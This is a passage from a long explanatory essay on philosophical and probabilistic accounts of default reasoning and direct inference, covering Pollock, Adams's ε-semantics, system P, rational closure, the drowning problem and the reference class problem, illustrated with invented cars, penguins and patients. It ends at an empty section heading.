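Two assumptions of irrelevance can each seem reasonable but contradict each other. Pollock describes a community whose building code allows only commercial buildings to be painted grey or to have more than one storey. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it has 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are commercial, 20 are grey and 50 have more than one storey. How many of the 50 multi-storey buildings are grey?

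Of 1,000 buildings, 20 are grey, or 2%. If the same percentage applies to the 50 multi-storey buildings, one of them is grey. But all 20 grey buildings must be among the 100 commercial ones, so 20% of commercial buildings are grey. If that percentage applies to the multi-storey buildings instead, ten of them are grey.

Pollock's rule of overlap defeat decides in favour of ten. Let B stand for buildings, A for grey, C for multi-storey and G for commercial. If every B that is A is also G, every B that is C is also G, and some Bs are not G, then the inference from P(A | B) to P(A | B and C) fails. In its place we should expect:

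P(A | B and C) = P(A | B) / P(G | B) = 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20

Every multi-storey building is commercial, and only commercial buildings can be grey. Most buildings are not commercial, so learning that a building is multi-storey raises the probability that it is grey. Subproperty defeat gives the same result, with commercial buildings as the intermediate class, but here we can work out from the code what proportion of commercial buildings are grey, without surveying them.

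Pollock argues that the mere existence of a class containing both the grey buildings and the multi-storey ones does not defeat the assumption of independence. Such a class always exists, because the buildings that are grey or multi-storey form one, so if its existence were enough, every assumption of independence would be defeated. The defeater has to be a particular class that we pick out in some other way, as the building code does. If we knew that 6% of the buildings are grey or multi-storey, we would need no default, because the axioms would give the share that is both as 2% + 5% − 6% = 1%, which is ten buildings.

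### The mechanic looked at another car

Suppose the mechanic calls back to say that he examined the wrong car. What should the owner now think about her lock?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pollock's theory counts a conclusion as warranted if some argument from all of a person's evidence supports it and is ultimately undefeated. An argument that has a defeater can still be ultimately undefeated, because the defeater may itself be defeated. The mechanic's report overrode the figure from the plant, and his phone call defeats the report. The argument from the plant's figure is then undefeated again, so its conclusion is restored without any new evidence about the lock.

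The owner does not have to remember her earlier probability. She works it out again from the premises that still stand:

| What the owner has reason to believe | Probability of a defective lock |
|---|---|
| Her car is a Xian | 0.09 |
| It also comes from the bad plant | 0.26 |
| It also has power locks | 0.30 |
| A mechanic found its lock broken | 1 |
| The mechanic had examined another car | 0.30 |
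| The papers in the glove box also belong to another car | 0.11 |

The last figure is 0.106 rather than the 0.09 she started with, because she can still see that her car has power locks. Of the 8,500 Xians with power locks in a fleet of 10,000, about 897 have defective locks, or 10.6%. If the papers had turned out to be wrong while the mechanic's report stood, the probability would have stayed at 1. Conditionalization, by contrast, starts from the previous probability and has no step for withdrawing evidence.

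A reasoner who withdraws evidence also withdraws anything she inferred from it. If the inspector discovers that his 2% figure for red Xians came from another make of car, the estimate for red Xians returns to 9%. The estimate for the other colours had risen to 9.8% only to balance the lower figure for red ones, so it returns to 9% as well.

### Are the classes we name typical?

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn objected that Pollock's theory of reasoning has no standard beyond intuitions about what a reasonable person would do. The counting argument is supposed to provide such a standard for default probabilities. It shows that almost all subclasses match their parent class, but the subclasses people ask about aren't chosen at random.

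The argument about ten million objects sets the default share of Gs that are Fs at one half when we know nothing about either. Pollock admits that this default almost never survives in cases of interest, because we usually ask about a share only when we suspect a connection. The same is true of many subclasses. People ask about one plant's cars, or about thirty-year-old men with cancer, because they think these cases may be different.

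We can also infer little from the count about the subsets that have names, because there are so many subsets in total. A fleet of 10,000 Xians has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, a number with more than 3,000 digits. If people could describe a trillion of these in words, all trillion could be exceptions and the share of exceptions would hardly change.

Pollock raises this worry himself. He says that the cases that interest us are highly structured, and that it is logically possible for all of them to be exceptions. He answers that an arbitrary set of cases has probability 0 of consisting entirely of exceptions, and that we cannot ask for a better guarantee. He replies to people who care only about one inference, which they will make once, that "all cases are single cases" and that anyone who reasons this way will tend to be right. Both answers assume that the cases we care about are a typical sample of all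 possible cases, and the worry is that they may not be.

His other, better reply is that we can often predict the exceptions to one default from another rule, as we can predict the surplus of grey multi-storey buildings from the building code. The remaining exceptions come from brute facts that nobody could have foreseen, such as the low fault rate among red Xians. Even then, once we know that this rate is 2%, it becomes the default for red Xians built on a Tuesday.

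The inspector's 2% also shows that our confidence has little to do with the count. The owner is confident that paint doesn't matter because of what she knows about paint and locks. Fewer than one in a billion billion of the possible selections of 1,000 cars from the fleet has a defect rate of 2% or less. If red Xians were like a random selection, she should assume that the inspector had miscounted. Instead, she would be mildly surprised and wonder whether the red cars came off a different assembly line.

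Thorn notes that the results of Pollock's later method depend on how we represent what we know, and he finds the indifference principles especially suspect. For example, the default share of red Xians is one half if we divide Xians into red and not red, but one third if we divide them into red, blue and other colours.

A more modest argument for the default does not assume that subclasses are typical. However we divide the Xians into groups, the average defect rate of the groups, weighted by size, is 9%. Using 0.09 for every car overestimates the rate for red cars and underestimates it for the others, but the errors cancel over the whole fleet. This justifies 0.09 as a betting rate for an owner who cannot tell whether her kind of car is better or worse than the rest, but it does not justify believing that red Xians have a defect rate of 9%.

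A default probability is also less reliable when someone had a reason for naming the class. If customers began asking about the plant because its cars kept coming back for repair, even an owner who had never seen the 30% figure would have been rash to assume 9%.

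## Default rules read as near-certain probabilities

People state most default rules without a number. Someone told that "birds fly" knows what to expect of a bird, but not what share of birds can fly. If the rule meant that a bird can fly with probability exactly 1, penguins would have to have probability 0, because they can't fly. In 1975 the philosopher Ernest Adams avoided this problem by letting the probability be as close to 1 as we like without having to reach it. Adams was studying the word "if". The computer scientist Judea Pearl later adapted his logic to default rules in *Logic and Probability*, a chapter of a 1988 book.

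On this reading, known as ε-semantics, "birds typically fly" means

P(fly | bird) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small positive number. Adams did not choose a value for ε. He defined what follows from a set of rules as ε shrinks to zero. A conclusion follows if, for every δ above 0, there is an ε above 0 such that whenever each rule has a conditional probability of at least 1 − ε, the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − δ. In other words, we can make the conclusion as near to certain as anyone demands by making the rules near enough to certain.

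### Penguins

Suppose that birds typically fly, that penguins typically do not, and that all penguins are birds. Let p be the share of birds that are penguins. At least 1 − ε of penguins cannot fly, so flightless penguins make up at least p(1 − ε) of all birds. But flightless birds of every kind make up at most ε of all birds. Therefore

p(1 − ε) ≤ ε, so P(penguin | bird) ≤ ε/(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.0101. Among 10,000 birds, at most 100 can be flightless, so at most 101 can be penguins, one of which flies. The limit shrinks as ε does, so "birds are typically not penguins" follows from the three premises, although none of them is about how common penguins are.

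If Tweety is a penguin, she is also a bird, so both rules seem to apply to her. But since all penguins are birds, P(fly | bird and penguin) equals P(fly | penguin), which is at most ε. The narrower rule therefore takes precedence without any added instruction to prefer it. It would do so even if we knew only that penguins are typically birds. The probability that a penguin cannot fly, given that it is a bird, would then be at least (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε), or about 0.99 when ε is 0.01.

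Ray Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, doesn't use probabilities. If Tweety is a bird, and flying is consistent with everything else we accept about her, we may conclude that she flies. We apply such rules until no more apply, and the resulting set of beliefs is called an extension. If Tweety is a penguin, and we also have a default rule that penguins don't fly, there are two extensions. If we apply the bird rule first, we conclude that she flies, which blocks the penguin rule, and applying the penguin rule first does the reverse. The logic doesn't favour the penguin rule, even though it is narrower.

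We can handle the exception by restricting the bird rule to birds that are not penguins. In *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues (1996) object that each new rule may then force us to re-examine all the old ones. They also point out that someone using Reiter's logic can adopt both "birds typically fly" and "birds typically do not fly", because the logic has no notion of contradictory rules. On Adams's reading, these two rules are inconsistent whenever ε is below one half.

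### Rules for reasoning with "normally"

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, asked what any sensible system of defaults should have in common. Their main system, P, has six rules for statements of the form "if A, normally B":

| Rule | In words |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | If A, normally A. |
| Left logical equivalence | If A and B are logically equivalent, whatever is normal given A is normal given B. |
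| Right weakening | If A, normally B, and B logically implies C, then if A, normally C. |
| Cut | If A, normally B, and if A and B, normally C, then if A, normally C. |
| Cautious monotonicity | If A, normally B, and if A, normally C, then if A and B, normally C. |
| Or | If A, normally C, and if B, normally C, then if A or B, normally C. |

Cautious monotonicity means that learning something we already expected should not overturn our other expectations. Kraus and colleagues illustrate it with a horse called Fireball. If we expect rain tonight and a win for Fireball tomorrow, we should still expect Fireball to win if it does rain. Their example for the Or rule is a party that will normally be great if John comes, and also if Cathy comes. Someone who hears that at least one of them is coming should expect a great party.

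These rules yield the same conclusions as Adams's definition. They fail if "normally" means "in at least 90% of cases". Suppose that 90% of Xians have sound locks and 90% have sound brakes (the brakes are invented for this example). If every Xian with bad brakes has sound locks, then in every hundred Xians, only 80 of the 90 with sound locks also have sound brakes. That is 89%, below the threshold, so cautious monotonicity fails. Kraus and colleagues note that any fixed threshold below 1 breaks both this rule and Cut. With Adams's definition, each step still loses a little probability, but the loss approaches zero as ε does.

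Few everyday defaults are nearly certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even "birds fly" falls well short, and compares the assumption of near-certainty to the frictionless planes of physics. The shortfall matters to the car owner, because if each of twelve parts is sound in 91% of Xians, there may be no Xian in which all twelve are sound.

### Many small exceptions

The Or rule fails in a similar way when "normally" means "mostly". Neufeld and Horton (1989), in *Conditioning on disjunctive knowledge*, imagine two courses, each with three science students and two arts students. The three science students are the same in both courses, but the arts students are different. Science students therefore make up 60% of each course, but only three of the seven students (43%) who take at least one course. An eighth student, who also studies science, takes neither course, so half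 of all the students study science. Learning that someone takes a particular course therefore raises the probability that she studies science, while learning only that she takes at least one of the two lowers it.

The effect can be as large as we like if there are enough courses. Suppose 99 science students take all of 9,801 courses, and each course also has one arts student who takes nothing else. Then 99% of the students in every course study science, but only 1% of all students do.

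Neufeld and Horton conclude that they can construct a counterexample for any reading of defaults as high probabilities. This is true for any fixed probability, but not for Adams's definition, in which ε shrinks while the number of courses stays the same. Combining two courses at most doubles the limit on the share of arts students, from ε to 2ε, which still goes to zero. With 9,801 courses, ε must be far below one in ten thousand for the limit to be useful.

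The example also bears on a common complaint about Reiter's logic, that it does not support reasoning by cases. If Quakers are normally pacifists and so are the Amish, his rules do not let us conclude that Smith, who is one or the other, is a pacifist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious limitation. Neufeld and Horton think a reasoner should sometimes treat "one or the other" differently from either case alone, and that Reiter's logic at least allows this. Reasoning by cases can go wrong when the groups overlap. If no one is both a Quaker and Amish, it is safe, because the share of pacifists in the two groups together lies between the shares in each.

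The computer scientist David Poole devised a harder puzzle in which every species of bird is exceptional in some way. Penguins do not fly, another species does not sing, another does not build nests, and so on. All we know about Tweety is that she is a bird. If we conclude that she flies, the same reasoning leads us to conclude that she is normal in every other respect, but she must be exceptional in some way because every species is. If we don't conclude that she flies, the rule that birds typically fly is useless. Poole showed that every system of defaults must therefore lack some desirable feature, such as allowing separate conclusions to be combined into one.

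Under ε-semantics, the penguin calculation applies to every species, so each makes up at most ε/(1 − ε) of all birds. Together, the n species include every bird, so n times this limit must be at least 1, and ε must be at least 1/(n + 1). With 10,000 species, ε cannot fall below about 0.0001. The rules cannot all approach certainty together, so they are inconsistent and we should not have adopted them all. Bacchus and colleagues' own method, which averages over possible worlds, avoids the puzzle in the same way.

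This answer is consistent, but it does not fit ordinary speech very well. Every species could be odd in some way while 99% of birds fly. Someone in that world could say "birds typically fly" without contradicting herself, and she would only mean something weaker than near-certainty.

### Yellow penguins

Suppose we learn that Tweety is a yellow penguin. Most people would still say that she cannot fly, because nothing connects colour with flight. The rules of system P do not support this conclusion. If 1% of penguins are yellow, and these are the only penguins that fly, then 99% of penguins cannot fly, but every yellow one can. The same could be true if the share of yellow penguins were any ε above zero, however small.

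The problem of the red Xians remains even when the wider rate is nearly 1. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give an example in which an irrelevant detail blocks a conclusion they think should follow. The detail can even concern a different animal. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we know that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Nemo is a whale. Under Adams's definition, we cannot conclude that Tweety flies, since flight might be rare among birds in situations where Nemo is a whale. So ε-semantics explains why the bird rule doesn't apply to penguins, but it does not justify applying the penguin rule to yellow penguins.

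Kraus and colleagues discuss a further rule, rational monotonicity, that would repair this. Under this rule, if we hold "if A, normally C" and do not hold "if A, normally not B", then we also hold "if A and B, normally C". We therefore withdraw a conclusion only when we learn something we had expected to be false. Penguins normally do not fly, and nothing in the three premises leads us to expect that a penguin won't be yellow, so yellow penguins normally do not fly either.

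Lehmann and Magidor (1992), in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, worked out a method that obeys this rule, called rational closure, and Pearl proposed the same idea under the name System Z. It ranks every possible kind of individual by how abnormal it is, and gives each the lowest rank that the rules allow:

| Kind of bird | Rule it breaks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flying bird that is not a penguin | None | 0 |
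| Flightless penguin | Birds fly | 1 |
| Flying penguin | Penguins do not fly | 2 |

We look at the lowest-ranked yellow penguins to find out what yellow penguins are normally like. No rule mentions colour, so these have rank 1, like other penguins, and cannot fly. By the same reasoning, green birds normally fly. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) describes rational closure as the commonly accepted basic method and as the basis for bolder ones.

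### The drowning problem

Suppose we add the rule that birds are typically warm-blooded. We would expect penguins to be warm-blooded too, but rational monotonicity does not let us infer this, because we have already derived that birds are typically not penguins. The ranking gives the same result. A flightless penguin breaks the rule that birds fly, which puts it at rank 1. A cold-blooded flightless penguin also breaks the new rule, but it stays at rank 1 because rank depends only on the most serious rule broken, not on the number broken. Since both kinds of penguin have the same rank, we cannot conclude whether penguins are typically warm-blooded. This failure, in which an exception to one rule stops penguins from inheriting any of the typical traits of birds, is called the drowning problem.

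Bacchus and colleagues give a case where rational closure's failure is harder to excuse. If yellow things are typically easy to see, a yellow penguin should be easy to see, but rational closure does not give this conclusion. Although penguins are unusual birds, we have no reason to think that yellow penguins are unusual yellow things. Real penguins are typically not yellow. If we add this as a rule, we can also no longer conclude that yellow penguins do not fly, because flying and flightless yellow penguins both get rank 2.

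Lehmann and Magidor defend the cautious result with another example. Suppose most Swedes are tall and blond, and we are about to meet Jon, a short Swede. They think we should not expect him to be blond. If most short Swedes turn out to be blond, we can add that as a rule. But if we had inferred that Jon is blond and then found that only half of short Swedes are, no rule of the form "if A, normally B" would remove the unwanted inference.

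The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a growing consensus that the drowning problem should not be solved. Suppose birds typically have strong forelimb muscles. We shouldn't expect a bird that cannot fly to have them, because the muscles probably have something to do with flight. This reasoning is convincing for muscles, but much less so for whether a yellow penguin is easy to see. Whether an exception to one default should block another depends on whether the two traits are connected, and a ranking that ignores the connection will sometimes be too cautious.

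Bolder methods break ties by counting the rules each individual breaks. Lexicographic closure treats the individual that breaks fewer rules as more normal, so it ranks a warm-blooded penguin above a cold-blooded one. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) turns to this method after showing that the drowning problem also arises in a newer logic. However, the result of counting depends on how we write the rules. With separate rules for height and hair, a short dark Swede breaks two rules and a short blond one breaks only one, so we expect Jon to be blond. With the single rule that Swedes are normally both tall and blond, each breaks one rule, so we have no expectation about his hair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same weakness in two other proposed solutions.

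Pollock's default for frequencies does not have the drowning problem, because it treats each property separately. Even if red Xians have an unusually low rate of lock faults, they still inherit the general rate of flat batteries. That seems right for batteries, but his rule would also lead us to expect strong forelimb muscles in flightless birds until we learned that those muscles are connected with flight.

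### Do people reason by these rules?

Researchers often defend these systems as resembling common sense. Pfeifer and Kleiter (2007), in *Nonmonotonicity and Human Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested this in four experiments with students at the University of Salzburg who had no special training in logic or mathematics. Each experiment had two groups of 20, and 154 of the 160 participants remained after Pfeifer and Kleiter excluded incomplete answers. The problems gave percentages instead of using the word "normally", which people interpret differently. Participants solved 14 versions of each main problem and could answer with a single percentage or a range.

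In the first experiment, one group read that 89% of the guests at a prom wear glasses and 91% wear a black suit. What percentage of the guests with glasses wear a black suit? This is cautious monotonicity with numbers, and the axioms limit the answer to between about 90% and 100%. The other group did not learn how many guests wear glasses, so any answer from 0 to 100% was possible. The later experiments used cars in a parking lot and skiers in a cable car. The main results were:

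| Experiment | Inference | Group size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cautious monotonicity | 19 | 52% of answers within the correct limits |
| 1 | Unrestricted monotonicity (nothing follows) | 20 | 27% of answers ran from 1% or less to 91% or more |
| 2 | Cut | 20 | 55% within the correct limits |
| 2 | Right weakening | 20 | 87% within the correct limits |
| 3 | Transitivity, with the premises in either order (nothing follows) | 20 and 20 | 62% and 50% within the limits for Cut |
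| 4 | Cut | 16 | 66% within the correct limits |
| 4 | Transitivity (nothing follows) | 19 | Ranges about as wide as in the Cut group |

Almost everyone accepted right weakening. In the fourth experiment, 33 of 35 participants gave a correct answer when asked how many people own a blue car, given how many own a blue Volkswagen. The support for cautious monotonicity and Cut is weaker. Pfeifer and Kleiter compare the 52% of answers that were correct with the 17% expected if answers fell evenly into six categories. But in ten of the 14 prom problems the upper limit was 100%, which leaves only three possible categories, so a third is a fairer figure for guessing. Participants still did better than that.

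Participants were also fairly good at noticing when no conclusion followed. More than half of those who did not know how many guests wore glasses saw that the percentage in suits could be close to zero, though many wrongly treated the overall percentage as an upper limit. In the second and third experiments, between 35% and 60% recognized that "if A, normally B" implies almost nothing about its contrapositive, "if not B, normally not A".

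Participants treated transitivity differently. In the fourth experiment, they read that 99% of the skiers in one cable car wear blue suits, and that 63% of the blue-suited skiers in the whole resort are instructors. This implies nothing about the share of instructors in the cable car, because its skiers might be unlike the others. Yet participants answered much as if the 63% described the cable car itself. Pfeifer and Kleiter suggest that people took the second statement to be about the same skiers as the first, as they might in conversation, or simplified a problem that was too complicated. But people would also answer this way if they applied the rate in a wide class to a narrower one when they knew no reason not to, which is the default that system P leaves out.

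The prom problem supports this reading less, since many people given it allowed that the rate among guests with glasses could be near zero. Answers also depend on the question asked, because someone who would bet on a black suit at 91% can still recognize that the true figure might be anything.

Rational monotonicity has done worse in tests. Pfeifer and Kleiter review a 2002 study by Da Silva Neves, Bonnefon and Raufaste, in which 88 psychology students rated how possible various combinations of facts were. The students' ratings fitted most of the rules of system P, but not rational monotonicity. A 2005 experiment by Benferhat, Bonnefon and Da Silva Neves was inconclusive about both rational and cautious monotonicity. Pfeifer and Kleiter did not test whether people withdraw a conclusion when new evidence arrives, but they cite earlier experiments in which people did so.

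## The rule of the narrowest class

The penguin rule takes precedence over the bird rule by arithmetic alone. But the owner of a Xian can't determine by arithmetic alone which frequency to apply to her own car, the 9% for all Xians or the 30% for those with power locks from the bad plant.

Reichenbach's advice was to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn breaks this down into two principles:

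1. If we know that an individual belongs to a class R, and that the target property has frequency r in R, we have a default reason to give the individual a probability of r.
2. This reason fails if we also know that the individual belongs to a class inside R in which the frequency is not r.

The narrower class overrides the wider one only if their frequencies differ. If the known frequency for Xians sold on Tuesdays were also 9%, the owner of one could cite either class. When several classes are nested, the rule is to use the smallest one with a known frequency, which gives our owner a probability of 0.30.

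The mechanic's inspection fits the same pattern. He opens the door panel and finds that the lock is defective, which means the frequency of defective locks is 1 in the class that contains only her car. That class lies inside every other class the car belongs to, so its frequency overrides all the others.

The rule ranks two classes only if one contains the other, so it does not help the owner of a red car from the plant. Its critics include Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, but Thorn finds some form of it in almost every account of direct inference.

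### Balls and draws

Kyburg (2013) argues in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* that the rule must be stated more generally than it first seems. Suppose half the balls in a room are black. Ball 18 is in urn A, which is in the room, and 80% of the balls in urn A are black. The balls in the urn are a subset of those in the room, so the probability that ball 18 is black is 0.8.

Now suppose that ball 18 is also the next ball to be drawn, and that half of all draws from the room produce a black ball. "Ball 18 is black" and "the next draw produces a black ball" are then either both true or both false, and Kyburg requires such statements to have the same probability. But the balls in urn A are not a subset of the draws from the room, because balls are objects and draws are events, so the simple rule gives no way to set aside the 50% for draws.

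Kyburg's subset principle closes this gap. Suppose we have a frequency p for the case under one description, and a different frequency for a class B that contains the case under an equivalent description. We can ignore the frequency for B if we know of a subset of B that also contains the case and has frequency p. In the example, B is the class of draws from the room, and the subset is the class of draws from urn A. If we know that 80% of the draws from urn A produce a black ball, we can ignore the 50%. Otherwise we can't, because the black balls might, for instance, lie at the bottom of the urn, where people seldom reach.

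How a case was selected can matter too. In another of Kyburg's examples, a room holds 100 balls, 50 of them black, in ten urns. Nine of the urns hold four black balls and one white ball each, and the tenth holds the other 55 balls, 14 of them black. If we know only that ball 18 is in the room, the probability that it is black is 0.5. But if someone chose an urn at random and then drew ball 18 from it, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14/55, or about 0.745, because the nine small urns hold only 45% of the balls but have a 90% chance of supplying the one drawn.

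Kyburg covers this case with a second principle, which he calls Bayesian because the calculation combines prior and conditional probabilities. His third principle is to use the whole sample rather than part of it. He thought these three principles were enough as long as each statistic was either exact or missing altogether. In *The Reference Class*, Kyburg (1983) admitted that in his earlier system it had been hard to be sure of having the right class.

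### Why the narrower figure is more accurate

Why should the owner trust the 30% more than the 9%? Thorn notes in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that advocates of the rule, including himself, had made little effort to argue for it, probably because it seems so plausible.

The rule of the narrowest class does not follow from the requirement to use all our evidence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated this requirement as a principle of total evidence, under which our new probability should be our old one conditional on everything we now know. Suppose we learn that a property has a frequency of 60% in a wide class and 90% in a narrower one. Carnap's principle does not require us to give a member of the narrower class a probability of 0.9, because our old probability conditional on this evidence may have been different.

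Thorn argues instead that the rule makes our probabilities as accurate as possible. He considers someone who has to give a probability for every member of a population, such as the probability that each Xian has a defective lock. She can sort the cars into classes and knows the frequency in each class. Thorn calls a policy for assigning these probabilities principled if it gives the same probability to any two cars she cannot tell apart. This excludes the policy of giving 1 to the 912 cars with defective locks and 0 to the rest. Someone who can see only the type of lock and the name of the plant could follow that policy only by luck.

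One common measure of accuracy is the squared error. If the owner gives a probability of 0.3 and the lock is defective, the error is 0.7² = 0.49. If the lock is sound, it is 0.3² = 0.09. When a share f of the cars in a class have defective locks and she gives each of them the probability q, the mean squared error is

f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = f(1 − f) + (q − f)²

Her choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals f. The best probability to give every car in a class is therefore the frequency in that class. For the Xians, the mean squared errors are:

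| Cars | Share of Xians | 0.09 for every car | 0.30 or 0.01, by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power locks, from the plant | 28% | 0.254 | 0.210 |
| All others | 72% | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| All Xians | 100% | 0.083 | 0.066 |

Thorn's result covers more than squared error. A scoring rule assigns a score S(q, 1) to the probability q if the statement is true, and S(q, 0) if it is false, with higher scores for greater accuracy. The rule is proper if people always expect to do best by reporting the probability they really hold. In symbols, for all r and s,

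s × S(s, 1) + (1 − s) × S(s, 0) ≥ s × S(r, 1) + (1 − s) × S(r, 0)

A scoring rule is strictly proper if every report other than s has a lower expected score. Negative squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper.

Under every proper scoring rule, the policy of using class frequencies scores at least as well as any other principled policy within each of the narrowest classes that the person can distinguish (Theorem 1). If the scoring rule is strictly proper, every other principled policy scores worse in at least one of these classes.

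In a class of n cars with frequency f, a principled policy gives every car the same probability q, so its total score is n × [f × S(q, 1) + (1 − f) × S(q, 0)]. By the definition of a proper rule, this is highest when q = f. Giving every Xian 0.09 is also a principled policy, so it cannot score higher than a policy that uses the narrower frequencies.

Thorn considers the objection that some cases matter more than others. An owner might accept a lower total score to be more accurate about the cars she is likely to drive. He replies that if she can recognize those cars, she can use the feature that identifies them to sort the cars into classes. The theorem holds for each class separately, so she would gain nothing by departing from the frequencies.

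A second theorem deals with incomplete descriptions. When the owner knows that a car is from the plant but has not seen its locks, the best principled probability is the plant's overall rate of 0.26.

The theorems also count against replacing frequencies with equal probabilities. In Thorn's example, 80% of a group's members are medium, 10% are small and 10% are large. Someone who gave every member a 1/3 chance of being large, because there are three sizes, would have a mean squared error of about 0.144. Using the actual frequency of 0.1 would reduce the error to 0.09.

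### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about a total over all the members of a class, but our owner has only one car. Of the 2,800 cars with power locks from the plant, 1,960 have sound locks, and their owners would have been closer to the truth with 0.09 than with 0.30. Using 0.30 still gives a better total because the owners of the other 840 cars gain more from it than these owners lose. Thorn acknowledges this limit and adds that the result also holds on average for a car drawn at random. Someone with a single car must still assume that it is like a random draw from its class.

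The choice of scoring rule matters too. A linear rule gives a penalty of 0.7 to a probability that misses by 0.7, and Thorn grants that this has some initial appeal. But under a linear rule, the best policy is to give every Xian a probability of 0, which has an average error of 0.091, compared with 0.132 for the class frequencies. An owner who is 30% confident that her lock is defective would expect to be more accurate if she were certain that it was sound. Thorn takes this as a reason not to measure accuracy with such a rule, since her 30% may be exactly what the evidence supports. It would be hard to call certainty that all 2,800 locks are sound accurate when 840 of them are defective.

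The person in the theorem also knows the exact frequency in every class, which few people do. Thorn extends the result to someone who has only an expected frequency, the average of the possible frequencies weighted by their probabilities. Using the expected frequency of the narrowest class then gives the highest expected accuracy of any principled policy. This guarantee is weaker because, as Thorn concedes, its force depends on whether the person's expectations are correct.

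### The patient who joins the wrong class

The classes so far have been obvious ones, such as the cars from one plant. The rule fails without some limit on what counts as a class.

The narrowest class that contains any individual is the class with no other members. Until the mechanic looks at the lock, the frequency of defective locks in the class containing only the owner's car is either 0 or 1, and she doesn't know which. If she always had to use the narrowest class, she could never draw an informative conclusion from statistics. Reichenbach's demand for reliable statistics deals with this, since "either 0 or 1" tells her nothing she didn't know already. (It is harder to say what to do when the narrow class has some statistics, but poor ones.)

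Other classes have excellent statistics and still give absurd results. Bacchus and colleagues describe a patient called Eric, who has jaundice. Since 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, the probability that Eric has it should be 0.8. But Eric also belongs to the class made up of himself and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis. Of 1,000 patients with jaundice, 200 do not have hepatitis, so this class has at most 201 members and at most one case of hepatitis, a frequency of no more than 0.5%. It is narrower than the class of all jaundiced patients, so by the rule Eric almost certainly does not have hepatitis.

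The same trick works in the other direction. In a class made up of Eric and the 800 jaundiced patients with hepatitis, the frequency of hepatitis is at least 800 in 801. Philosophers call such classes gerrymandered, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a chosen result.

Thorn's accuracy argument helps show what is wrong here. Every jaundiced patient belongs to a class of this kind, with their own name in place of Eric's. A doctor who used these classes for all 1,000 patients would give each a probability of almost 0, although 800 have hepatitis. Her mean squared error would be about 0.79, compared with 0.16 if she gave each a probability of 0.8. This is a good reason to reject Eric's class, but not a general test for recognizing others like it.

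### Banning "either-or" classes

Kyburg and Pollock both allow a class to serve in direct inference only if it corresponds to a projectible property, the same condition that Pollock places on the statistical syllogism. Thorn objects that neither gives a criterion for projectibility, so they can only invoke it case by case to remove counterexamples. According to Bacchus and colleagues, the restrictions in effect ban classes defined by "either-or". Eric's class is one of these, because each member is either a jaundiced patient without hepatitis or Eric himself.

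Banning either-or classes would rule out some useful statistics. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease, appears only in babies from two populations, Jews of eastern European descent and French Canadians from a certain area. Suppose we know that 2% of the babies in these two populations combined have the disease. This ordinary medical statistic would help a doctor with a patient from either population, but the doctor could not use it under the ban because the combined population is an either-or class.

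The Xians are another example. The 1% defect rate applies to all Xians except those with power locks from the plant, so it covers Xians that come from another plant or have manual locks (or both). Under a strict ban, the owner of such a car could not use the 1% rate and might have to use 9% instead. Checking for the word "or" would not reliably identify these classes, since "all other Xians" describes the same class without it.

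Bacchus and colleagues add that the restrictions do not remove every troublesome class, as Kyburg himself noticed. They conclude that any method based on reference classes needs some restriction of this kind, and that the existing ones are inadequate.

### Thorn's test

It is better to ask where the statistic came from. Thorn adapts Pollock's example of a sea tortoise called Herman. Suppose that at least 90% of birds can fly, that there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, and that we know nothing about whether sea tortoises fly. For every 100 sea tortoises there are at least 1,000 birds, of which at least 900 can fly. So at least 900 of these 1,100 animals, or about 82%, can fly. Herman belongs to the combined class of birds and sea tortoises, so under the rule, he would have at least about an 82% chance of being able to fly.

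The classes in the Herman and Tay-Sachs examples have the same logical form, but only the Tay-Sachs figure seems usable. We worked out the 82% from what we know about birds alone, and Herman is a tortoise. The 2% came from both populations together, and we know nothing that distinguishes one from the other.

Thorn's solution extends the test he used for the urn of 100 balls, which compares a narrower class with an anonymous subset of the same size. For Herman, he applies the test to the birds, which are what remains of the combined class without the sea tortoises. We know that at least 90% of the birds can fly. We couldn't say as much about the animals left after removing an anonymous group the size of the sea tortoises, so the inference from the combined class fails. By the same test, the doctor can use the 2% figure for Tay-Sachs.

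Gerrymandered classes require a further condition, because they can also wrongly defeat other probabilities. Thorn's example is a dachshund called Flint. Of 100 dachshunds, 70 live to be at least twelve, so Flint's probability of doing so should be 0.7. Now consider the class of Flint and all the dachshunds that die before twelve. If Flint dies young, the class has 30 members, none of which reaches twelve. If he doesn't, it has 31, and he is the only one that does. Either way, the frequency of reaching twelve is at most 1/31. We know far more about this class than about an anonymous group of dachshunds, so on the earlier test alone, its frequency would override the 70%.

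Thorn therefore counts a statistic as relevant to an individual only if we could have calculated it without treating the individual separately in a way that reveals a relevant difference from the other members. We can't calculate the frequency in Flint's class without treating Flint separately, and when we do, we know that all the other members die young but don't know this about Flint. The statistic is therefore irrelevant to him and can neither support nor override a probability. The same reasoning rules out Eric's class.

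Someone can also gerrymander the target property. More than 90% of Mondays are workdays, so more than 90% are either workdays or Aristotle's birthday. If next Monday is a holiday, it seems to follow that it is very probably Aristotle's birthday. Thorn intends his condition to exclude such arguments as well.

This solution is more precise than an appeal to projectibility, and it keeps the useful either-or classes. It is also harder to apply, because to show that a statistic is irrelevant, we would have to show that every possible way of deriving it singles out the individual. Thorn accepts that this may sometimes be impossible in practice, but replies that we need only check the statistics we actually use, and for these one acceptable derivation is enough.

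### Explaining why something happened

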